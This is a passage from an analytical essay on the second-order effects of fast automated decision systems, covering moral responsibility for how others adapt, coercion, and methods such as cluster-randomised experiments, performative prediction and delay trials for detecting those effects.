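The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended this kind of reply with an extreme case in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists, not Abrams, would be responsible for the deaths. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) reproduces his principle of the intervening action. If A's action leads to harm only because of what B then does, A is not morally responsible for the harm when B knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly.

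The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a similar test. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their statement that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person who intends to exploit the situation normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility.

Most people who adapt to a fast system don't meet Gewirth's conditions. The analyst who gives up her research doesn't intend share prices to become less informative, and may never find out that they have. A driver who cuts in close to a robotaxi only wants to change lanes. The principle fits some of the Queensland car owners better, since those who falsely named another driver did so knowingly. The slow shop falls in between. It raises its prices on purpose, but if it is naive, it doesn't know that its rival's program is the reason higher prices are profitable.

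The law adds a condition that matters more here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, B's act relieves A of responsibility only if B acts independently of any motive that A supplied. If a guest leaves the front door open and a thief walks in, the thief had his own reasons for stealing. But the slow shop stops cutting its prices because its rival's software has made cuts unprofitable. The fast shop supplied that reason, even though the slow shop wanted profit all along and the software only changed how to get it. Matching prices isn't robbery, but it supplies a reason in the same way that a mugger gives a man a reason to hand over his wallet, even though the man already wanted to stay alive.

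Joel Feinberg, who criticised Hart and Honoré, held that the more expectable someone's behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal connection (quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond*). The first premise already requires a foreseeable response, so Feinberg's test would rarely relieve a deployer of responsibility.

Gewirth's principle also seems to excuse too much. Suppose the terrorists would spare the city if Abrams merely put on a red hat. If he refused, they would still be the ones who knowingly blew up the city, so the principle would clear him of responsibility for the deaths. Pomona College raises this difficulty for threats that don't require anyone to violate a right, and finds the result too strong. Abrams should obviously put on the hat, because the deaths matter to his choice even if the principle settles who is to blame for the explosion.

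Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the view that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain tells Jim, a visitor, that if he kills one captive, the other nineteen can go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams says that the killings may be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but that Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Yet he also finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking that Jim could simply reply that it was none of his business. Williams objects to treating other people's acts as morally equal to one's own, so his view can still give the deaths some weight.

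A deployer also has a weaker case than Jim for denying responsibility. Jim walked into a situation that others had created, whereas the lender set up the system that its borrowers have to cope with.

People give special weight to free choice when they judge causes, and Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for this in experimental psychology. They may therefore blame a deployer less when others made the final decision. That can be fair, but an assessment that left out every harm involving a free choice would miss nearly all second-order effects.

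### Choices made without time to think

The argument that other people chose freely is weakest when a system leaves them no time to choose. In the English case of *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lit squib, a small firework. Other people threw it onward to protect themselves, until it exploded and put out someone's eye. The court held the original thrower liable. The others meant to throw the squib, but had no real opportunity to consider what else to do. *Novus Actus and Beyond* derives a similar principle from cases about victims, whose immediate reactions courts can attribute to whoever put them in the situation.

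A fast system can put people in much the same position. An officer with four minutes to judge a missile warning chooses less freely than one with a day. But the officer's government may have had years to prepare for that moment. If it adopted launch on warning in peacetime, it made that choice slowly and is responsible for it, even if a rival's weapons had shortened the warning. A deployer is responsible only for the time its own system took away, not for warning time lost to faster weapons.

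Many people who adapt to a fast system have plenty of time to decide how. The slow shop has a week to think about its price, and the analyst has months to decide whether research is worthwhile. In these cases, the argument for holding the deployer responsible rests on the reason the system gives people to change their behaviour, not on lost time.

A person can be partly responsible for a choice that someone else made slowly and carefully. In the English case of *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former partner, who survived in constant pain. Long afterwards, doctors in Belgium ended his life at his own request. The Court of Appeal said that a jury should decide whether she had murdered him, but the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that she did cause his death, because only extreme suffering had led him to ask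 for it. The jury's verdict shows that responsibility for another person's choice remains contested when that person had time to reflect.

### Can people veto a policy by threatening to behave badly?

If other people's bad responses count against a policy, people might block a good policy by threatening to respond badly. Suppose a town plans speed cameras that send tickets the same day, and expects them to prevent 10 injuries a year. A group of drivers announces that if the cameras go up, they will race through side streets, which would injure 12 people a year. If the town counts those injuries, the cameras seem to do more harm than good, so the drivers can stop the plan by threatening to do wrong.

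The town should count those injuries, but only in proportion to how likely they are. Once the cameras are in place, the drivers gain little by carrying out the threat. If there is a one in four chance that they do, the expected number of injuries is 3, and the cameras still prevent a net 7.

One consideration that Pomona College takes from Gewirth's discussion of Abrams is that yielding to one terrorist group may encourage others to try something similar. Even if the drivers were certain to carry out their threat, dropping the cameras would avoid only 2 injuries a year. If the drivers' success encouraged another group to block a similar scheme elsewhere, 10 more people would be hurt. The town could also keep the plan and put cameras on the side streets.

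Some reactions may deserve no weight because of the attitudes behind them. Williams imagines a prejudiced majority that wants to remove a harmless minority. He argues that a utilitarian has good reason to ignore the majority's discomfort, because it rests on views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. The town might likewise ignore the drivers' resentment of a rule that protects other people, but it must still consider the people those drivers would injure, who don't lose their claim to safety because somebody else behaves badly.

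Most second-order effects involve no threat. The slow shop would raise its prices whether or not anyone counted the increase as an effect of its rival's software. It isn't trying to make the rival remove the software, so counting the increase doesn't give it a veto over the software's use.

### Losing to a faster competitor

Businesses often lose customers to faster rivals, and they have no grievance merely because people preferred a competitor. If a bakery starts delivering bread in 20 minutes instead of two hours, a slower bakery may lose $500 a week. An assessment should count that loss, but also the benefits to customers and to the faster bakery.

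This defence is much weaker when customers lose as well. In the two-shop example, the slow shop earned slightly more once its rival could react at once, but buyers lost about twice as much as the two shops gained together. The complaint there belongs to the buyers rather than to a competitor. The analyst who loses her profit to a fast trader may only have lost a contest, but if she then gives up her research, other investors lose the information it provided and nobody else gains it.

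### Is fast price-matching coercion?

Brown and MacKay's phrase "coercive equilibrium" suggests that the slow shop might be a victim too. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick set out conditions for coercion that most later writers have adopted or answered, according to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*. To coerce someone into not doing something, a person must knowingly threaten to respond in a way that makes doing it a substantially worse choice. They must make the threat in order to prevent the action, and intend the other person to realise this.

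Price-matching software easily makes undercutting a worse choice, but whether it meets the other conditions depends on what its owner intends. A manager who buys it to attract bargain hunters isn't threatening anyone, even if it leads rivals to stop cutting their prices. A naive shop that raises its price because of its own sales figures never realises that it faces a threat.

Nozick also had to distinguish threats from offers. A threat leaves someone worse off than some baseline and an offer leaves them better off, so the distinction depends on the baseline. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does as he says. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick takes as the baseline whichever course of events the person receiving the proposal would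 prefer, so he concludes that the slave faces a threat.

The slow shop would prefer a rival that kept its price at $10 all week, and compared with that baseline, matching the cut is a threat. But what counts as normal can change. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a worse offer. After a year of instant matching, the slow shop would expect it, and the program would stop being a threat even though nobody had changed it.

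A baseline set by rights is more stable. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that Nozick sets the baseline only by people's prior rights, and that some critics would also consider what produces the most good. A shop has no right to make its rival keep a high price, so on the rights view the rival does not threaten the shop by matching its price cut.

The committed program in Brown and MacKay's model is even harder to call coercive. A slow shop that refuses the target price only faces an ordinary fast rival, so the fast shop is making an offer that the slow shop can turn down without losing anything. If the fast shop used a program to punish refusal by selling at a loss, that would be closer to a threat, because it would be giving up profit to hurt its rival.

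By Frankfurt's reasoning, the higher price doesn't coerce the buyers either. They are still worse off, so the absence of coercion doesn't show that the deployment was harmless.

### Harms that are too distant to weigh

James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, can't guide anyone, because almost all the results of an act are unknowable. MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explains part of the argument using Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust. That decision greatly changed which people would later be born, and nobody can trace everything that followed. If only consequences mattered, we could hardly tell whether he acted wrongly, but we plainly can, so consequentialism must be false.

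A deployer could use similar reasoning to dismiss second-order effects. If a robotaxi's caution holds up traffic for a few seconds, some strangers will meet who otherwise wouldn't have, and different children will be born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that such effects can be large and that they probably won't cancel out. For example, if 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal probability, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. But nobody has more reason to expect good results from the delay than from its absence. The unforeseeable effects therefore make no difference to the expected value of either choice, and an assessor can rely on the foreseeable ones.

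A slow shop's response to fast pricing is foreseeable in a way that a particular child's birth is not. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) distinguishes between sensitive and insensitive causes. Pressing a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. A particular child's birth depends on countless accidents, and a small change to any of them could have prevented it. The shop's response is more like the lamp, because it follows from incentives that exist in many different markets. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) makes the related statistical point that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know what most of those consequences are.

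Other second-order effects are harder to assess. Sometimes there are good reasons to expect an act's unforeseen effects to be better than the alternative's, good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The effect of algorithmic trading on research may be an example.

An assessor can still work with a range. Suppose a possible harm would cost $10 million, and experts put its probability anywhere from 10% to 40%. The expected cost is then between $1 million and $4 million. If the system's benefits are worth $500,000, it fails whichever expert is right, and if they are worth $6 million, it passes. The experts' disagreement changes the result only if the benefits are worth between $1 million and $4 million. Leaving the harm out would treat its probability as zero, although every expert puts it at 10% or more.

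### Who gets the slow decision?

Fast decisions can also harm some people more than others, which Susser discusses as temporal fairness. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook had a separate system, XCheck, for politicians, celebrities and other influential users. When its software flagged one of their posts, Facebook sent it to better-trained staff for further review instead of deleting it straight away. Ordinary users got what the newspaper called "a kind of rough justice". Facebook had created XCheck because it feared bad publicity from mistakes involving famous people. That is a poor reason to judge them more carefully, although wrongly deleting a politician's post may also deprive many readers of it.

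Susser's other example is car loans. Banks routinely install devices that let them disable a car remotely the moment a borrower misses a payment. They use these mainly against "subprime" borrowers, who have low credit scores. Borrowers with better scores get time to make up a missed payment before they lose the use of their cars.

The people who face instant decisions also have to do most of the adapting. An ordinary Facebook user has reason to avoid a joke that software might misread, while a celebrity can hope that a person will understand it. A subprime borrower may have to set aside cash for her car payment, though she can probably afford this less easily than someone with a good credit score.

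People generally want time and care before a penalty but a quick answer when they apply for something, so a slow decision is not always a privilege. Susser points out that the benefits of automation, such as instant loan approvals and shorter visa waits, also tend to be shared unequally. He cites the political theorist Elizabeth Cohen, who argues that making one person wait longer than another for the same right treats their time as less valuable. Susser also suggests that if a system improves with use, the first people it judges may suffer more of its mistakes.

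### Three verdicts on one car loan

Suppose a lender tells 1,000 subprime borrowers that it will now disable their cars as soon as a payment is late, instead of after ten days. This reduces the lender's losses, and it passes on the savings, so each borrower pays $120 a year less. But 40 borrowers who need their cars for work start putting the car payment first and go without medicine, which harms each of them as much as losing $1,500 a year would. To keep the example simple, everyone pays on time, so no cars are disabled.

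A consequentialist who adds up these amounts would favour instant disabling, because borrowers save $120,000 and the harm comes to $60,000. One who gives the harm more than twice as much weight as the savings, because it falls on the worst off, would favour the ten-day wait. Both would prefer a policy that kept the savings and avoided the harm.

On a rights-based view, small savings for many people don't automatically outweigh a serious harm to a few. Gewirth held that everyone has rights to freedom and well-being, because people generally need both to act successfully (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*). Necessary medicine plausibly falls under well-being. But the lender hasn't taken anyone's medicine, so whether it has violated a right depends on what the borrowers agreed to and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

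This verdict would change if the lender kept the device secret. Susser reports that drivers often don't know their cars contain one. If this lender's borrowers neither knew about the device nor expected it, they couldn't adapt to it, so none of them would skip medicine because of it. The second-order harm would disappear, but the lender would have deceived its customers and might one day leave one of them stranded without warning. A rights-based view could condemn that regardless of how the total harms and benefits compared.

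Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. A borrower who goes without medicine is $1,380 worse off under instant disabling, even after her saving, whereas nobody loses more than $120 a year under the ten-day wait. She can therefore reasonably reject instant disabling.

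Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after they know how a policy will affect them. If all 1,000 borrowers faced the same 4% risk of going without medicine, each would expect to lose $60 and save $120, so all of them might accept instant disabling in advance. But the poorest borrowers can probably guess that they face a higher risk. If the 40 who went without medicine all came from the poorest 80, each of those 80 would expect to lose $750 to save $120, and would have good reason to object even in advance.

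## How can an assessment detect these effects?

All three verdicts on the car loan depended on knowing that 40 borrowers would go without medicine. A lender that tested instant disabling against last year's payment records would not discover this, because last year those borrowers still had ten days to catch up. To find a second-order effect, an assessor must either predict how people will adapt or observe them after they have had time to adapt.

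### What a replay test measures

Let W be the outcome that matters to the assessor, such as consumer surplus. The old system is s0 and the new one is s1. Other people's behaviour is b0 before the change and b1 once they have adapted. The total change then splits into two parts:

W(s1, b1) − W(s0, b0) = [W(s1, b0) − W(s0, b0)] + [W(s1, b1) − W(s1, b0)]

The first bracket is the first-order effect and the second is the second-order effect. A replay test, which runs old records through the new system, can measure only the first-order effect because the records contain only b0. Adding more records makes that measurement more precise but doesn't help measure adaptation.

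In the two-shop example, both shops charged 0.667 before one of them could react instantly. If an assessor replays the fast software against the rival's old price of 0.667, the software also charges 0.667, because that is its best response. The test therefore shows no first-order effect. Once the slow shop adapts, it charges 0.714, the fast shop charges 0.679, and consumer surplus falls from 0.889 to 0.850. The whole loss of 0.039 is second-order.

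The committed program, which steers the slow shop towards a price of 1.062, would pass the same test because it charges its own high price only when the slow shop charges 1.062, and that price does not appear in the old records. Yet it eventually reduces consumer surplus by 0.399, about ten times as much as the ordinary fast program does. An assessor could discover the high price by testing the program on prices that no shop has ever charged. That would show how the program responds to 1.062, but not whether a real rival would charge it.

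### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study a similar problem called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it is later used on. For example, an election forecast can affect turnout and campaign spending, and so the result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that the data shift when an updated model is deployed, not when its parameters are updated.

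Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. A model θ gives rise to a distribution of data, D(θ), once people respond to it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its performative risk is its average loss on the cases that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data that results from its own deployment.

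The pricing programs show the difference between stability and optimality. If we treat the slow shop's price as the data and the fast shop's lost profit as the loss, the ordinary fast program is stable, because the slow shop charges 0.714 and the fast shop can't improve on its reply of 0.679. But it isn't optimal, because it earns 0.460, less than the committed program's 0.546. The committed program isn't stable, because when the slow shop charges 1.062, the fast shop would earn more by undercutting it.

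This example also shows that an assessor can't rely on the deployer's performative risk alone. The program that is optimal for the fast shop leaves buyers with a surplus of 0.490, compared with 0.850 under the stable program. To count effects on third parties, the assessor has to include their losses in ℓ.

Many deployers retrain their models regularly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that when people adapt to each new model, retraining can lead to the worst possible one. In a version of the paper's example, the model is a number θ from 0 to 2, people respond so that z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. If the deployer starts at θ = 2, then z is 1.5 and the loss is −1. On those data, the best model is θ = 1.5, with a loss of −1.125, so retraining looks worthwhile. But people adapt to the new model, z falls to 1.125, and the loss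 rises to −0.56. The same thing happens in every later round, and θ and the loss both approach 0, which is the worst result possible. An assessor who checked each update against the latest data would approve all of them.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how people respond to different models, then choosing a model with those responses in mind. In strategic classification, this gives the outcome in which the deployer leads. The distribution D(θ) depends only on the model, so it is the same for two copies of a model even if one reacts in a second and the other in a week. An assessor interested in speed therefore needs to include reaction time, τ, and write the distribution as D(θ, τ). The assessor can then ask what happens when τ changes and θ doesn't. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that do well on the data they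 bring about, which is a different task from measuring the effect of τ.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

Technology companies usually test a change on real people with an A/B test. They give the new version to a random group and compare its results with everyone else's. This works if each person's outcome depends only on the version that person gets. When one person's version affects another's outcome, statisticians call it interference.

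Suppose a lettings site has 1,000 listings with 10 bookings each, and it raises its fee on a random half of them. Each of those listings loses 1.5 bookings on average, of which 1 is lost to the site altogether and 0.5 moves to a listing with the old fee. Listings with the higher fee now average 8.5 bookings and the others average 10.5, so the site concludes that the increase reduces bookings by 2 per listing. But if it raised every fee, guests would have no cheaper listings to move to, and each listing would lose only 1 booking. The test's estimate is twice the true effect, which is about the largest error that earlier studies of online marketplaces had reported.

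Interference from adaptation can even reverse the result. Suppose a coin toss decides which shop in the two-shop example gets the fast software. Both shops then raise their prices, the one with the software to 0.679 and its rival to 0.714. An A/B test would suggest that the software cuts prices by 5%, because the rival has adapted to the software too and its price no longer shows what would have happened without it.

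### Randomising whole markets

An assessor can avoid much of this error by randomising whole groups of people who affect one another. Given many towns like the one in the example, the assessor would put one fast shop in each of a randomly chosen half and none in the rest. The average price would be 0.696 in the towns with a fast shop and 0.667 in the others, and the difference would correctly measure a fast shop's effect on the average price.

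Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, compared the two kinds of test using a fee increase for some Airbnb hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomised the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same randomly chosen fee. When fees were randomised by listing, the increase appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Randomising by cluster lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.277.

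Most of the interference probably came from guests choosing between listings, since hosts rarely looked at their competitors. In a typical month, only 13.3% of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area. So although the experiment shows that the method removes interference, it provides little evidence of how hosts adapt.

Randomising by group gives an assessor far fewer units to compare. A thousand shops randomised by town across 40 towns provide only 40 units, so chance differences between towns matter more. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) found, in a simulation built on Airbnb data, that randomising by group reduced bias by up to 62% but made estimates significantly more variable. Effects can also spread between groups, for instance when a chain sets one price for the whole country. Some systems, such as a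 nuclear rivalry that uses fast warning software, can't be split into separate groups to randomise.

An assessor with only one market can run a switchback experiment, switching the market between the old system and the new one at random times. Holtz and colleagues warn that this is hard when one period affects the next, as on Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book. Adaptation creates the same difficulty, because a shop that reprices on Sundays can't respond to software that its rival turns on every Monday and off every Friday. Each period has to last longer than people take to adapt, which would be almost five months for the naive shop in Brown and MacKay's simulation.

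### Varying the delay but not the decision

If a new system is both faster and better informed than the old one, randomly assigning markets to one or the other measures the combined effect of both changes. To isolate the effect of speed, an assessor can have the same software make the same decision at the same moment in every market, and vary only how soon the decision takes effect. The software decides before the delay begins, so a longer delay can't give it more information.

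In the two-shop example, the fast shop could set its best response to the slow shop's price immediately in some towns, after three days in others, and at the end of the week in the rest. The slow shop would charge 0.714, 0.693 and 0.667 respectively. If it charged the same price whatever the delay, the software's rule would be a better explanation of that price than the software's speed.

Tests that vary the delay are feasible, as the randomly timed Czech speeding tickets and Friedman and Oprea's games showed. Delay had no effect on later speeding in the Czech study but a large effect on cooperation in the games, which is a good reason to test each setting rather than assume that speed always matters.

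Delay is harder to vary where it could hurt someone. An assessor can't delay a car's emergency braking on a public road, so they would have to use a driving simulator. People may also respond to the speed they expect rather than the speed they experience. To separate the two effects, the assessor could tell a random half of the participants truthfully how long the system takes and let the others find out by using it.

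### Staged release

Companies often release a new version of a product to 5% of users, then to more, so that they can stop if something goes wrong. These stages also provide evidence of interference, which means that users affect one another. If there is no interference, the measured difference between users with the new version and those without it should stay roughly the same as the share grows. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a test that combines data from successive stages. The test can be added to a company's existing testing platform and doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the interference arises.

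*Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) uses the stages of a release to choose between rival explanations. The method leaves out one period at a time and selects the model that best explains how outcomes vary over the release. In simulations, it selected models better than the alternatives tested.

In a staged release, an assessor can still miss adaptation by looking only at those who might get the product. Suppose each of many towns has one slow shop and one rival that will eventually get fast software. At every stage, rivals with the software charge 0.679 and those without it charge 0.667. Because this difference never changes, the assessor can't use it to detect interference. The slow shops' prices do change, averaging 0.669 when 5% of their rivals have the software and 0.690 when half do. To detect the effect, the assessor therefore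 has to collect data on people who will never use the product.

Even then, prices could rise from stage to stage because of inflation, or because people are gradually adapting to the earliest release. Keeping some towns at an early stage while others move on helps to separate these causes from the effects of the later stages.

### Simulated populations

In a simulated market, an assessor can try a risky system without harming anyone. *Magentic Marketplace*, by Microsoft's Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing the effect of speed among AI agents. It simulates a market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants and building contractors. The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Some never waited for a second offer. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 was choosing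 contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

When shopping agents got 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, which made them more likely to receive a poor early offer and accept it.

Bansal and colleagues warn that a market that rewards the first reply could start an arms race in which businesses spend money on answering faster instead of on improving what they sell. Their experiment measured the reward for answering first, which is a reason to expect that race, but it couldn't show the race itself because the agents did not learn from earlier rounds or adapt to them. The results also depend on the order of the offers, so they don't show whether a lead of one second gives the same advantage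 as a lead of an hour. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding repeated rounds in which agents learn. An assessor could then test adaptation to speed directly by letting sellers choose between a quicker reply and a better product, and by varying how long replies take.

Later models may behave differently, so the figures describe 2025 agents better than current ones. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents choose hotel or travel options, treats its results as evidence of a model's preferences only if the model first passes a test for the first-offer effect.

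A simulation can show only the kinds of adaptation its agents are capable of. For example, if its designers forget to let traders leave the market, the simulation won't show any of them leaving.

### Wargames

Wargames replace the simulated agents with people, which helps when nobody knows how to model the decision. Observers can also hear players explain why they acted. But a single game, such as RAND's, can't isolate the effect of speed.

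A proper comparison would take many games. Suppose a crisis escalates in 20% of games with slow machines and 40% of games with fast ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an assessor would need about 80 games of each kind. The players in a game influence one another, so each game counts as one observation, however many people take part. AI players would make 160 games affordable, but someone would first have to show that they respond to time pressure as officials do. Even with human players, nobody dies when a player misjudges an attack, so the results are better evidence of which mechanisms operate than of how likely a war is.

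### Monitoring after release

Assessors can observe how people behave after a system's release, but to detect a change they also need records of how people behaved before it. These records should start before the deployer announces the system, because people may adapt to what they expect.

A system's own performance data are a particularly weak guide to these effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that its own data can't show to be less than optimal. The manager of the fast shop sees a rival charging 0.714 and software responding with the best possible price. Routine checks all confirm that the software works, but they don't show that the rival used to charge 0.667. Keeping a few randomly chosen markets on the old system would preserve a basis for comparison, as long as people there don't adapt to what happens elsewhere.

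A high-throughput system can affect many people even if it changes behaviour only slightly. Suppose a moderation system covers 50 million people, 10% of whom normally post nothing in a given week. If fear of the filter raises that to 10.2%, it has silenced another 100,000 people. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would probably miss this, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. Detecting it reliably would take about 350,000 people in each group, and more if they influence one another. A large platform has enough users for such a trial, but outside researchers usually don't have access to that many. The assessor should therefore decide before the trial how small a change would matter, and report the total number of people affected as well as the percentage.

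People may also finish adapting before anyone reviews the system. If half of the remaining change happens every three days, 99.9% of the total change is over within a month. A reviewer who compared the second month with the first would see almost no difference and might conclude that nobody had adapted. Daily measurements in the first weeks would show the change and how long it took, which would help decide how often to review the system afterwards. Some responses, such as doing less research on companies, may take years to appear, so measurement would need to continue after those first weeks.

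What to measure depends on who might adapt and how. These are some of the signs that a system's own logs are likely to miss:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Online retail | How often slower rivals cut prices, and what they charge |
| Share trading | How much market makers offer to buy and sell, especially on turbulent days |
| Content moderation | How many harmless posts people make, as well as how many break the rules |
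| Credit and insurance | Errors in a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed |
| Roads | How much room other drivers leave, and when pedestrians step out |

For credit and insurance, checking a random sample of decisions measures errors more reliably than counting appeals. If a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, checking 5,000 at random should reveal about 50 errors, whether or not anyone complained.

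### What recent proposals ask for

Four recent proposals would extend AI assessment beyond tests of a model's output. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues call for field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks, with random assignment, so that evaluators can see how they adapt. They also call for red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and for shared testing hubs, because they found no existing infrastructure dedicated to second-order effects. They mention speed only as a benchmark question about how long a model takes to run. Their participants are users of the system, so the tests would miss effects on non-users, such as a slow shop or a pedestrian, unless evaluators recruited them separately.

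*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage process in which evaluators ask the people concerned what worries them, design a test, run it, analyse the results, report them and then monitor the system in use. The paper illustrates the process throughout with a school that fears its teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot, but it reports no trial. It recommends recruiting people who don't use AI, which brings the process closer to covering third parties. The paper mentions latency, the delay before a system responds, only as something that existing technical monitoring covers.

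The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to build some of the missing infrastructure. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while scripted chatbot sessions ran the same tasks. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six groups of measures for people deciding whether to use a system. One possible measure is whether an organisation's decisions become faster, so FRAME would record speed as an outcome rather than vary it as a test condition. The white paper describes plans and reports no trial results.

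Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, examine how parts of an AI system controlled by different organisations affect one another. In their example, a worker tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing each component separately could miss this outcome. The report is a first-order effect, and a second-order effect would begin if colleagues heard about it and stopped confiding in the chatbot. Neumann and Singh call for methods that trace data through the whole chain and test different configurations, but they don't discuss varying the chain's speed.

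None of the four proposals treats speed as a variable, but all of them could. FRAME, for example, would compare different configurations of a system on the same tasks, and one of these could have a built-in delay. It would be harder to include people affected by the system's decisions, such as a panel of small retailers who set prices in competition with the software.

### Does such testing cost too much or come too late?

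Supporters of these proposals admit that field tests are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. Schwartz and Waters answer that many organisations could share panels instead of each recruiting its own. Whether a test is worth its price also depends on how likely it is to change the decision.

Suppose a new system will bring a total benefit of $1 million over a year if people don't adapt badly, but cause a loss of $3 million if they do, and the chance that they do is 20%. Releasing it untested is worth $200,000 on average. A perfectly accurate trial costing $200,000 would raise this average to $600,000, because the deployer would release the system only if it was beneficial. If the trial also delayed release by three months, the average would be $400,000. But if that three-month trial had only a 50% chance of detecting bad adaptation, the average would fall to $175,000, slightly less than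 with no trial. The objection therefore holds for some tests, particularly those too small or too short to detect adaptation.

These sums include everyone's gains and losses. A deployer that counted only its own might never pay for the trial. In the pricing example, both shops earn more after the slow one adapts, so neither has a reason to look for the harm to buyers. A regulator or a group of customers would have to fund the trial or require it.

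An assessor can first work out whether a faster reaction would give anyone else a reason to change their behaviour, which costs much less than a field trial. For the tablet shops, this took only a few sales figures. If nobody would gain by changing, a field trial is less urgent, though people may still adapt out of habit or false belief. If some people have a strong incentive to change, the assessor knows whom to observe and what they are likely to do.

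A trial of the delay itself can remain useful even if a company replaces its software before the trial ends, although this is when the complaint that results come too late is strongest. People may be adapting to features that later versions share. If a new release matches price cuts as quickly as the old one, a slow shop still has no reason to cut its prices. The results would therefore remain useful for as long as later versions kept the same speed and a similar rule.

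## When does slowing a system down help?

If an assessor varies a system's delay and finds that other people behave better when the system is slower, that is a reason to consider slowing it down. But how it is slowed matters, because a delay can leave people's incentives unchanged or make them worse.

### Races and responses

A delay that applies to everyone does little when two parties are racing to react to the same event. Suppose news raises a share's value. A fast trader sends an order to buy at the old price after 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the market maker offering that price sends a cancellation after 10. If the exchange delays every message by 350 microseconds, the order arrives after 355 and the cancellation after 360, so the fast trader still buys at the old price.

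If the exchange delays only the orders that accept standing offers, a market maker can cancel an outdated offer before a fast trader accepts it. A market maker who expects this protection can offer better prices. But the exchange can't easily tell which orders come from fast traders, so ordinary investors' orders have to wait too, and the offer they are trying to accept may be withdrawn in the meantime.

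IEX, a US stock exchange, delays all its customers' incoming orders by about 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This "speed bump" protects "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges. IEX's software updates those prices without going through the coil, so they have usually changed before a fast trader's order arrives. An offer at a fixed price isn't protected, because its owner's cancellation has to go through the coil too.

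A uniform delay can do more when the fast party is responding to the slow party's action. Suppose price changes at the two tablet shops take effect a day after the shop submits them, and stay secret until then. If the slow shop cuts its price to $9, it has a day of extra sales before its rival can match the cut. Its weekly profit after the cut is then $351 instead of $330, which is still less than the $400 it earns by staying at $10. With a four-day delay, the profit would be $416, so the slow shop would have a reason to compete again. Any delay shorter than about 3.3 days would inconvenience both shops without changing what the slow one does.

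Advance notice would have the opposite effect here. If the slow shop had to announce its price cut a day early, the fast shop could match it from the first minute. But notice helps people who need time to prepare or object. A borrower who is told ten days ahead that her lender will disable her car has time to find the money without giving up her medicine.

### Trading in batches

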